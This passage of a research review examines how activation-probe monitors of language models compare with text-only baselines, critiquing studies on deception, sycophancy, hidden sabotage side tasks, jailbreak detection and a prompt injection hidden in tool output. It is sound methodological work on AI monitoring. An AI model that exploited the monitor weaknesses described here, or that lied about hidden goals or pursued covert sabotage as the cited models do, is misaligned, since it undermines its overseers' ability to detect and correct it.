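The argument stops applying when something besides the text changes the activations. Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to a model's activations or subtracted it, and trained monitors to tell which. The monitors succeeded even though the text had no bearing on the sign. Differences in model weights have a similar effect. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two models about the same hidden goal, which only one of them had been trained to pursue, and both denied having it. Their probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes a stricter comparison by forcing models with different hidden concepts to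 give the same neutral reply to the same request, so that the reply cannot reveal the concept.

These are useful demonstrations that a monitor can read something besides words. But an operator usually monitors one known model whose activations nobody has tampered with, and the inequality holds in that case.

### Usable information

Shannon information is a poor guide here because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that reader with a limited family of readers, *V*, such as all linear classifiers on word counts. They define the usable information, or V-information, as

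*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*)

*H*_V(*Y* | *X*) is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the best reader in the family assigns to the correct label when given *X*. *H*_V(*Y*) is the same average for the best reader without *X*. If half of the documents in a set are harmful, the best reader without the text assigns each label a probability of 0.5, so *H*_V(*Y*) is 1 bit per document. If the best word counter assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 for every document, *H*_V(*Y* | *X*) is 0.15 bits. The difference, 0.85 bits per document, is the usable information for word counters.

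Suppose someone encrypts the documents. The Shannon information stays the same, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. The word counter gets gibberish and can do no better than 0.5, so the usable information falls to about zero. Decrypting the documents brings it back to 0.85 bits. Computation can therefore create usable information but not Shannon information.

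A language model's layers can work somewhat like decryption, turning a text into numbers from which a linear classifier can pick out properties that it could not find in word counts. Pimentel and colleagues, working only with Shannon information, doubted that searching activations for linguistic structure made sense, and called for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied that Shannon information was never the right target. They treated the choice of a family of readers, such as linear classifiers, as a hypothesis about the form in which the model encodes a property. Their paper, *Conditional probing*, also proposes a way to measure what activations add to a baseline.

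Any advantage claimed for a monitor depends on which classifiers were used to read the activations and the text. "The activations contain information that the text lacks" should become something like "a linear classifier extracts more information from these activations than a word counter extracts from the text". A language model reading the same text can extract information that a word counter misses, so the advantage may disappear. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) limits its conclusion accordingly, saying that it tests for an advantage over particular text representations and classifiers, "not the absence of predictive information from text".

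The amount of training data also affects the comparison. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with simple word vectors for identifying parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, the activations contain at least as much information as the word vectors, since one can work out the word from them. But the estimates were higher for the activations in only five languages, because the classifiers had too few examples to learn from. Too few examples can also cause a gap between a probe and a text baseline, so both should at least train on the same labelled examples.

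### Matching the text to the probe's position

A token's activations reflect everything before it and nothing after it, so a probe that reads one token at the end of a reply has indirect access to the system prompt, the user's request and any reasoning still in the model's context. A baseline that reads only the reply has much less information. The baseline for a claim about the model's internals should read all the text up to the last token the probe uses, and nothing later. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* applies this cutoff exactly, down to the character.

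The system prompt is easy to overlook when deciding what the baseline may read. Jayabahu told models to be honest or deceptive, then inserted replies that stated no answer, so none could be a lie. Probes on those replies still distinguished the two instructions. If the replies had been lies and honest answers, the same probes might have looked like lie detectors, and they would have looked even better compared with a baseline that couldn't read the instruction.

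Something like this may have helped the probes in *Telling FIBS*. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on software agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. On one set of scenarios, the best probe scored 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. But the text monitors could not read the agent's system prompt, which presumably contained the instruction, while the agent's activations could reflect it. Hiding the instruction from the text monitors makes sense as a simulation of real sabotage, which would not come with written orders, but then the probe should not have had any to detect either. The result is still good evidence for the claim about cost, because the probes were far cheaper to run.

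Reasoning causes the same problem. In *Why2Speak*, the prompt-only baseline scored 0.631, while the probe scored 0.664 before the reasoning and 0.976 after it. Leaving the reasoning out of the baseline's input can be legitimate, for instance to test how well a monitor would work on a model whose reasoning is unreadable, but then the model should also compute the probe's activations without the reasoning in its context. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for two of their three model families.

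If the probe reads activations from the response, the baseline should read the response too. If the monitor has to act before the model replies, the baseline should read only the text available before the reply. Sometimes a baseline uses more information than its name suggests. In *Before the Choice* (2026), the baseline used seven features of the prompt plus the model's choice between two actions. It scored 0.195, and the probe scored 0.020. The paper rightly calls this a "text-and-observed-choice" baseline, because the result does not show that the prompt alone would have beaten the probe.

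Tool output is text as well. In a second experiment by Oldfield and colleagues, an agent reviewed proposed code changes, and the data returned by a tool contained a hidden instruction to accept them. A baseline given only what the user and the agent wrote would have missed the instruction that changed the agent's behaviour.

Metadata is different because the model may never have read it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests its text baseline with and without each question's subject area and an annotator's guess at its difficulty. A high score with these labels can reveal that the way the dataset was built gives away the answer. But it doesn't show how well a text classifier could perform in deployment, where no annotator has rated the questions, so researchers should report the scores with and without metadata separately.

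Output probabilities come from the model's last layer and are not visible in the transcript, so they are a level of access between text and activations. They can be very informative. In the hint experiment, a score computed from the probabilities of the two possible answers reached 0.92 to 0.96. The distinction between text and output probabilities matters for interpreting *Why2Speak*, in which one version of the model was trained to give its decision immediately, as a single token. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text baseline. The comparison was fair in that both had access to the same prompt. But the model was about to output its decision, so its output probabilities would probably have predicted it just as well.

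### What shuffled labels and control tasks test

Some researchers check their probes without a text baseline, either by retraining the probe on random labels or by replacing its weights with a random direction. These checks are worth doing, but they don't show whether the probe outperforms a text baseline.

The best-known version comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could learn these labels only by recognizing words and memorizing their assigned tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

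| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network was barely better on the real task and much better at memorizing, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity therefore mainly measures the probe's capacity, but the activations also affect it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights.

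Shuffling labels across whole texts is a separate check. With the labels shuffled, no probe of any size should beat chance on new texts. If one does, something is wrong with the test, such as choosing the best of many layers after seeing the test scores.

Shuffling the labels and testing a random direction can't detect an artifact in the dataset. Suppose the harmful prompts never end with a full stop and the harmless ones always do. A probe that detects the full stop will be right almost every time. With shuffled labels it will fall to chance, since the full stop no longer predicts the label, and a random direction will probably do badly too, so the probe passes both checks. A text-only baseline that looks at the last character would match the probe and expose the problem.

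*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, blurs this distinction. It takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, and low selectivity as a sign that the probe may have used spurious features. But a spurious feature is related to the real labels and not to the random ones, so a probe that relies on it can be highly selective. *Represented but misread* (2026), which looks for information about a text's authorship in activations, runs the two checks separately. It repeats its probe with shuffled labels, and it compares the probe with classifiers that use character sequences, word sequences and surface statistics such as text length and punctuation.

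## Baselines built from words, length, format and parts of the transcript

Running the simplest text-only baselines first makes sense because the cause is usually obvious when one of them scores well. If response length alone separates lies from honest answers, a researcher knows what to fix in the data. If a large text classifier got the same score, the researcher wouldn't know the cause. None of the baselines in this section needs a language model, and all of them should use the same training and test examples as the probe.

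### The most common label

The first baseline ignores the text and always gives the most common label in the training data. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used 500 examples from RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers that experts checked for made-up content, and 347 of them had the same label. Always giving that label would be right 69% of the time, so a detector with 69% accuracy on these examples may have learned nothing. The baseline's AUROC is always 0.5, because every example receives the same score.

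A majority-class baseline accounts only for one label being more common than the other. *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (2022) calls it a poor baseline because two equally common classes of sentence may still differ in vocabulary. A probe that is right 70% of the time looks impressive against a 50% baseline, but the finding would be a false positive if a classifier using only word counts also reached 70%.

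### Length and format

The length baseline is a small classifier trained on two numbers, the token counts of the prompt and the response. A high score means that the label correlates with length. The correlation may come from how the examples were collected or from the behaviour itself (refusals tend to be short, for instance).

Length can still separate two classes that have the same average length. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, described earlier, removed the longest and shortest conversations until both classes had the same mean length. But suppose every sycophantic reply has 20 tokens, while half of the other replies have 10 and half have 30. Both means are 20, and ranking replies by length gives an AUROC of 0.5, yet a rule that checks for exactly 20 tokens classifies every reply correctly. Sorting lengths into bins, or using a small decision tree,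 would detect this pattern. Because the study matched the length of whole conversations, the replies alone could still have differed in length.

A format baseline works the same way but counts more things: line breaks, bullet points, digits, capital letters, question marks, quotation marks, code blocks and answer options. It also uses the last character of the text. It can detect that one class came from a tidier source than the other, but nothing about vocabulary or meaning.

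In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared a probe on Llama 3.3 70B with two baselines of this kind, prompt length and the number of special characters. The probe separated test prompts from prompts typical of real use with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction in the activations 0.517. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation and was not simply exploiting spurious correlations.

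The results rule out those two counts as the main explanation, but they leave vocabulary untested. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which evaluation-specific terminology made tests recognizable, and they noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often contained more structured or formatted elements. They also chose the probe's layer by its AUROC on this same test, which slightly favours the probe.

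The probe learned its direction from a different dataset than the test prompts, so the fair baseline would have been a word-count classifier trained on that same dataset. A second word-count classifier, trained on some of the test prompts and scored on the rest, would have shown how well their labels can be predicted from wording alone.

### Source dataset and template

Researchers often take positive examples from one dataset and negative examples from another. The baseline for this is a lookup table that records the most common label for each source in the training data and gives that label to every test example from that source. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful prompts come from a collection of jailbreaks and 10 from a forum, while 20 of 100 harmless prompts come from the jailbreak collection and 80 from the forum. The lookup table would label everything from the jailbreak collection harmful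 and everything from the forum harmless, and it would be right 85% of the time.

The same table works for templates, such as a fixed question with different names filled in. In the sycophancy study, the user pushed back with one of ten stock phrases, chosen at random. A lookup table of those phrases would show whether some made the model give in more often. If some did, the effect on the model's behaviour would be real, but a probe could score well by recognizing the phrase.

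If every source has only one label, the table is right 100% of the time, and we cannot tell from the data whether a probe has learned the label or the source. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a dataset in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions each from the benchmarks LogiQA 2.0 (deductive reasoning), ARC-Challenge (inductive reasoning) and αNLI (abductive reasoning, or choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on Qwen3-14B, reading the last token of the question at layer 32 of 40, identified the type of reasoning, and therefore the benchmark, with 100% accuracy.

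To find out which of the two the probe had learned, Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the format from the activations. They used regression to predict each activation vector from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what remained was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

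That conclusion is too strong. Regressing activations on the source predicts roughly the average activation vector of each benchmark, so subtracting the prediction leaves three groups whose averages are all about zero. When the groups have equal averages, the best weights for logistic regression are all zero, and it performs at chance. This would happen even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly, because removing the source also removes the label. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this among their limitations and leave to future work a milder test that removes only option count and response length.

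Another of their checks seems to have gone wrong. A classifier given only the number of answer options scored 33.3%, which is chance, yet they take this as confirmation that the feature is easy to exploit. The abductive questions had two options and the others had four, so a working classifier would have identified every abductive question and guessed half of the rest correctly, scoring about 67%. The probe was nearly perfect even on the two benchmarks with four options, so option count cannot have been its only clue.

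The study shows that the original 100% result can't be interpreted, but it doesn't show that the activations lack information about reasoning. When source and label coincide, neither a lookup table nor a text classifier can show whether the activations contain that information. The researcher needs at least two sources for each label, to train the probe on some and test it on the others.

### Counts of words and characters

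A TF-IDF classifier is the most important baseline in this group because it can pick up vocabulary, many format clues and often the source dataset. The settings below mostly follow those of the TF-IDF classifier in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, a study of safety classifiers.

| Setting | Suggested value |
| --- | --- |
| Word sequences | One and two words, up to 50,000 features |
| Character sequences | Three to five characters within a word, up to 50,000 features |
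| Repeated words | 1 + ln(count), so that ten uses count as 3.3 |
| Vocabulary and TF-IDF weights | Computed from the training examples only |
| Classifier | Logistic regression, with the penalty on large weights chosen by cross-validation inside the training set |

Character sequences help a classifier handle variations in spelling and word endings. "Stealing" shares "stea" and "teal" with "steal", so the classifier can recognize it even if only "steal" occurred in training. Character sequences also keep punctuation, which standard word counters often discard along with one-letter words such as "I". Two other studies used the same range of three to five characters. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) found it through an automated search on toxic comments, with about 30,000 features, and *Baszta* (2026) used it alongside single words and word pairs for Polish safety labels.

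Computing the vocabulary from training examples alone keeps test-set information out of the word-count classifier. Related examples also need to stay in the same split. If the correct answer to a question is in the training set and the wrong answer is in the test set, the classifier learns to associate the topic words they share with correct answers, and it can score below chance.

A high score means that vocabulary alone is enough to predict most of the labels in that test. A word counter can't detect meaning that depends on word order over more than a few words, and it has no weights for words that weren't in its training data. It also needs many labelled examples. The one in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* did better on toxic language with about 5,000 examples (0.90) than with 500. If a word counter would still improve with more examples, its score understates how much the text reveals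 about the labels. The sycophancy study had only about 800 training conversations in each dataset, so its word counter might have come even closer to the probe with more data.

Probes can need fewer examples than word counters. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the probe for emotions was right 58.7% of the time after training on 80 examples per emotion, already above the word counter's 54.6%. With 320 examples per emotion, it was right 63.6% of the time. Going from 240 to 320 added only 0.4 points, so the probe's accuracy had nearly levelled off. Training the word counter on different numbers of examples would show whether its accuracy had levelled off too.

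*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* trained a toxicity probe on one model and transferred it to a second without using any labels for the second model. The transferred probe scored 0.95. It should be compared with a word counter trained on the same labels as the original probe, rather than on 500 labels or none, because a word counter doesn't depend on any model and can use those labels too. The relevant gap for toxicity is therefore about 0.05, compared with 0.14 for sentiment. According to the paper, word counters do well on some standard safety benchmarks because the same distinctive keywords appear in training and test, and do substantially worse when those keywords are held out of training.

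Text from a new source is harder for any classifier, but the drop in performance isn't always larger for word counters. *Baszta* compared its word counter with a fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish relative of BERT. On data like the training set, the word counter's average score across harm categories was 0.868 and HerBERT's was 0.911. On a different dataset they fell to 0.462 and 0.496, so HerBERT's advantage was slightly smaller. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found a larger difference. The researchers tried several kinds of word counter on their synthetic training conversations and kept the best, but it still did significantly worse than their probe on the more realistic test sets. That comparison is fair because both detectors learned from the same data. But it doesn't show how well the wording of the test sets alone can predict the labels. Measuring that requires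 training the word counter on examples from the same source as the test.

Word counts also did badly in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, where the probe caught far more of the unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed than they did. This is probably because the classifier had already caught most items with obviously harmful vocabulary, leaving those whose words looked innocent. This makes the task well suited to showing an advantage over word counts.

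The comparison favours the probe in two ways, however. The researchers tuned the penalty on large weights for the probe but left it at the software's default for the word counter. They also counted an item as caught only if the detector gave a mistaken verdict a probability above one half. A less confident detector exceeds that threshold less often, even if it ranks the items almost as well. Neither detail is likely to explain such a large gap in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, but comparing the probe and the word counter at the same false-positive rate would give a better estimate of the gap.

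### One part of the transcript at a time

The same TF-IDF procedure can run on just one part of a conversation. These are partial-input baselines in the original sense, and each points to a different problem:

| Text the classifier reads | What a high score suggests | What it cannot detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt only | The instructions determine the label, so the probe may be detecting the instruction | Whether the model followed the instruction |
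| User's prompt only | The topic or difficulty of the request predicts the label before the model replies | What the model actually did |
| Response only | The wording of the reply gives the label away | Whether the reply fits the request or contradicts something earlier |

A high baseline score is not always a problem. If a probe predicts which questions a model will get wrong, a prompt-only classifier should do fairly well, because some topics are harder than others. The probe then needs to beat that score to show it detects more than difficulty. In deception datasets, the system prompt often tells the model to lie or be honest, so a classifier that reads only the system prompt can be right every time. Researchers then have to check whether the probe still works when the model disobeys, or when its reply to a deceptive instruction contains no lie.

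The word counter in the sycophancy study was a response-only baseline. GPT-5-mini wrote the opening of each conversation, in which a user makes a false claim or states an opinion and an assistant corrects or disagrees with it. The researchers then added a message of pushback from the user and had Gemma or Llama write the next reply. GPT-5-mini cut this reply down to the part that stated Gemma's or Llama's position, and GPT-5 labeled the conversation as sycophantic or not. The shortened replies had very recognizable wording. One sycophantic reply from Gemma begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", while two of the non-sycophantic ones begin "Okay, I understand you disagree."

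| Model and subject | Word counter | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama, facts | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Each test set had about 100 conversations, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance, even though the scores are averages over five random splits. The 0.08 gap for Llama's opinions is more substantial, but the probe read the final token of the conversation, so it could use the user's claim and the assistant's first answer. The word counter was given neither. Running it on the whole conversation would show how much of the gap came from that context. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader of the conversation should reproduce them. The probe's lead on Llama therefore probably means that Llama's activations make the answer easier to find.

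Parts of a transcript can look harmless separately when the label depends on how they combine. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* includes an example, which it calls policy mismatch:

| | Model complies | Model refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | mismatch | no mismatch |
| Harmless request | no mismatch | mismatch |

If the four cases are equally common, neither the request nor the reply predicts a mismatch on its own. A linear word counter that reads both still has an AUROC of 0.5, because it can only add evidence from the request to evidence from the reply, and no such sum ranks both mismatches above the other two cases. In the paper's data, a linear combination of the probes' scores for harmful requests and refusals reached an AUROC of 0.906, while a classifier that could also multiply the two scores reached about 0.975. A text-only baseline can use the same method, with one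 word counter for the request, another for the reply, and a final classifier that receives both scores and their product.

Other labels depend on whether the reply agrees with a document in the prompt. For these, a simple baseline is the share of words, names and numbers in the reply that are not in the document. It would catch an invented date but miss a reply that rearranges the document's own words into something false.

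### A text score that needs the answer key

Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a different kind of text baseline in *PARALLAX*, which compares 22 methods of detecting hallucinations (statements a model has made up) on twelve models and six datasets. They argue that much of the reported progress comes from how researchers built the benchmarks. According to the paper, four of the datasets put a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt. In the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, a model writes its own answer and someone labels it afterwards.

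Their text baseline turns the hallucinated answer and the reference answer into TF-IDF vectors and computes the cosine similarity between them. The similarity is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The table gives the baseline's AUROC alongside those of two supervised probes on Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA is logistic regression on the last token's activations at one layer, and DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduced, uses the differences between four upper layers.

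| Dataset | Answers | Text similarity | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval | supplied | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal | supplied | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | supplied | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | supplied | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | model's own | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | model's own | not given | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude from the 0.98 score that a method with a similar score on HaluEval is responding to surface differences in the text. They discount any result within 0.05 of the text score. The general concern is reasonable, but this score is poor evidence for it.

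Nobody could use this baseline as a detector, because it needs the reference answer, and an operator who had that would not need a monitor. The published formula also can't produce the reported results. It compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer whichever of the two the detector is judging, so both answers to a question get the same score. TruthfulQA has 817 questions with one answer of each kind, so the formula would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but the paper reports 0.69. The researchers presumably ran something else, perhaps the similarity between the answer under test and the reference. In that case, a correct answer copied from the reference would score 1, and a high AUROC would be little evidence that anyone could spot the wrong answer without the reference.

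Right and wrong answers can also differ in wording without the words revealing which are wrong. "Paris" and "Lyon" have no words in common, but a classifier that receives only "Lyon" cannot detect the error without the question, which asked for the capital of France. Conversely, right and wrong answers could be almost identical except that the wrong ones tend to include "approximately", which a classifier trained on word counts would quickly learn.

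The direct check would be to train a TF-IDF classifier on the answers and their labels, without the reference, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not report one for any of the six datasets. For the four datasets with supplied answers, their better evidence is a second run of DRIFT on HaluEval, using answers the model wrote itself. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This suggests that the supplied answers made detection much easier, though some of the drop may have occurred because the model's own mistakes were harder to detect than those written for the benchmark.

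The missing classifier matters most for HaluBench, where the scores of 0.91 are the paper's main positive result. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of the problem because the prompt contains no answer, but their own text score there is 0.77 (a diagram in the paper shows about 0.50). HaluBench also covers several subject areas, and if hallucinations are more common in some of them, a lookup table of sources would score above chance. DRIFT did nearly as well on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model (0.90) as on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. That would be unsurprising if the probes were responding to the wording of the answers, although small models may also be good at recognizing these errors. The result shows that supervised probes can detect these labels, but without a word-count classifier trained on HaluBench, it doesn't show whether they need activations to do so.

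On RAGTruth, almost every method scored near chance. The paper gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all of them, but its results include one score of 0.39 and one of 0.78. The method that scored 0.78 uses how much activations vary across ten sampled answers. The test set had only about 100 answers, so a detector that guesses at random would score outside 0.44 to 0.56 about a third of the time. A modestly accurate probe could therefore have scored near chance. Without a trained text baseline, it is also unclear whether the labels are hard to predict by any method or only with these probes. RAGTruth answers are supposed to stick to source passages, so an obvious baseline would be the share of names and numbers in an answer that its source doesn't support.

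### Which of these to report

Every report on an activation monitor should include the accuracy of always predicting the most common label, a classifier on length and format, and a tuned TF-IDF classifier on all the text up to the probe's last token. If the examples come from more than one source or template, the report should also include a lookup table that predicts the label from the source or template. These baselines take little computing time. The report should give the TF-IDF classifier's scores for at least two training set sizes, so that readers can tell whether it had enough examples.

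Which parts of the transcript the baselines should read depends on the claim made for the monitor. A monitor that predicts what a model will do needs a prompt-only baseline. One that detects deception or sycophancy needs a response-only baseline, and also a system-prompt-only baseline if instructions produced the behaviour. If the label concerns how a reply relates to a request or a document, the baseline needs features that compare the two. If the claim is only about cost, partial-transcript baselines are optional, but a word counter run on the full text is essential because it may cost less than the monitor. Scores that use the reference answer should be reported with the description of the benchmark, separately from the detectors.

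## Test sets in which the wording does not give the label away

A probe can barely improve on a text-only baseline that scores near 1.0. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. Even a perfect probe would beat a baseline of 0.98 by only 0.02. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, sampling error typically moves a score of 0.98 by about 0.01, so a real lead would be hard to tell from luck. To find out whether activations add anything, researchers need prompts whose labels are clear to a careful reader but hard to guess from the vocabulary.

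### Where word counts nearly match probes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed that the usual harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart by their wording. They paired one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset at a time, trained probes and a text-only baseline on 80% of the prompts, and tested them on the rest. The probes, which used the last token's activations in the model's last layer, were right more than 98% of the time. The baseline was naive Bayes, which estimates how much more often each word or short word sequence occurs in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, then multiplies those ratios. It was right 84% to 100% of the time, and more than 95% of the time on most pairs.

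Wang and colleagues suggest that the probes may therefore be matching surface patterns too. But equal accuracy can't show that two classifiers use the same features. Suppose every harmful prompt in a dataset asks for something dangerous and begins with "How to", while no harmless prompt does either. One classifier could detect the dangerous request and the other the words "How to", and both would be right every time. Only prompts that have one of these features without the other can show which one each classifier uses.

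The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, together with one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. Across seven models, the probes flagged between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They correctly labelled 79% to 95% of the harmless instructions in Dolly.

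It's hard to tell from these figures how much the probes had lost. Every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so accuracy on HarmBench is just recall at one threshold. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of the Dolly prompts, which is compatible with any AUROC from 0 to about 0.90, depending on how the prompts below the threshold rank. A badly placed threshold probably isn't the whole explanation, since the probe flagged more harmless prompts than harmful ones, which is worse than guessing at that threshold. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) uses a better measure for harmful-only datasets. It computes an AUROC for each one by ranking its prompts against the same pool of harmless prompts.

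The 2025 version of the paper gives naive Bayes scores only for the training datasets, so we don't know whether word counts would have done even worse on new ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, word-count classifiers did do worse on unfamiliar data, and the probe outperformed them there.

### Changing the content and keeping the sentence

In their most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each prompt with innocent ones without changing the grammar or length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag the rewritten prompts, but across three models and four harmful datasets, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them.

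GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts to change their phrasing while keeping their harmless meaning. For probes that had trained with Alpaca as the harmless dataset, most of the false alarms disappeared:

| Model and source of the prompts | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and reworded prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
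| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that the probes were responding to phrasing, and much better evidence than the near-tie with naive Bayes, because here a prompt's phrasing and its harmfulness suggest different labels. Logistic regression and a small neural network made about as many mistakes on the cleaned prompts as the original classifier did.

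The experiment has two weak points. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned prompts may read like misspelled harmful requests. The experiment also lacks a fourth set of prompts, made up of harmful requests reworded in the same way, which would show whether the probes detect harm as well as phrasing or respond almost entirely to phrasing.

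Vocabulary also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for models that refuse too much. It includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. But the prompts were ordinary ones from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, which naive Bayes would probably have classified well too. Asking about the cleaned prompts would have been a much better test of whether the models understood the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

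### Holding out whole datasets

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. Their experiments don't support a claim that broad, because the team trained every probe on one harmless dataset and one harmful dataset. Any classifier could get the labels right by learning which dataset a prompt came from. The same was true in Sahoo and colleagues' study of reasoning types.

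Activations contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained a linear classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to identify the source dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones.

A probe tested on a dataset that was left out of training can't score well just by recognizing the dataset. Fomin trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each. Two of the datasets used identical system prompts, so Fomin merged them to avoid training a probe on one and testing it on a near-copy. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they didn't. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

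Some of that drop may not come from shortcuts, since a new dataset can contain kinds of attack missing from the training data. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset where half the prompts were malicious, so knowing the source would not have revealed the label. Fomin also found that removing 14 features that seemed tied to particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.001, and does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. A word counter trained and tested on the same splits would help to interpret the gap. If the word counter fell from 0.99 to 0.60 while the probe fell to 0.91, the results on the held-out datasets would be evidence for the probe.

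### Matched pairs

A matched pair is a harmful prompt and a harmless prompt that share the same alarming words. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts written as contrasts, such as how to kill a Python process (safe) and how to kill a person (unsafe). Both prompts contain "kill", so a classifier that only counts words learns little from that word.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used these pairs for training as well as testing. This discourages a probe from learning to flag every "kill", because that rule gets half of the training examples wrong. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each with one or two safe types and the unsafe prompts that match them, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. This kept matching prompts on the same side of the split, so their shared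 words could not push a word counter below chance.

The best text-only baseline counted sequences of three to five characters and scored 0.728. Counting single words scored 0.679. Prompt length averaged 0.508, but its score ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across the eight groups, so unsafe prompts were clearly longer in some groups and clearly shorter in others. A classifier couldn't use length in a new group without knowing whether the unsafe prompts there were longer or shorter, but matching length within each group would have been cleaner.

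All four probes beat the character counter in all eight groups. Tsatsos then trained the same classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which other researchers had built differently. The test used 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but were classed as safe in OR-Bench's moderation process.

| Model | Probe on XSTest | Lead over text | Probe on OR-Bench | Lead over text | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
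| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

The XSTest result shows that probes can do more than count words, but the OR-Bench result shows that much of their advantage over the text classifier depended on how the XSTest pairs were written. The classifier fell from 0.728 on XSTest to 0.640 on OR-Bench, and three of the four probes fell considerably further. Only the probe on the largest model kept its full lead. OR-Bench's labels come from moderation, so a few of the false alarms may be disagreements about what is harmful, but such disagreements probably don't explain false alarms on a third of the prompts.

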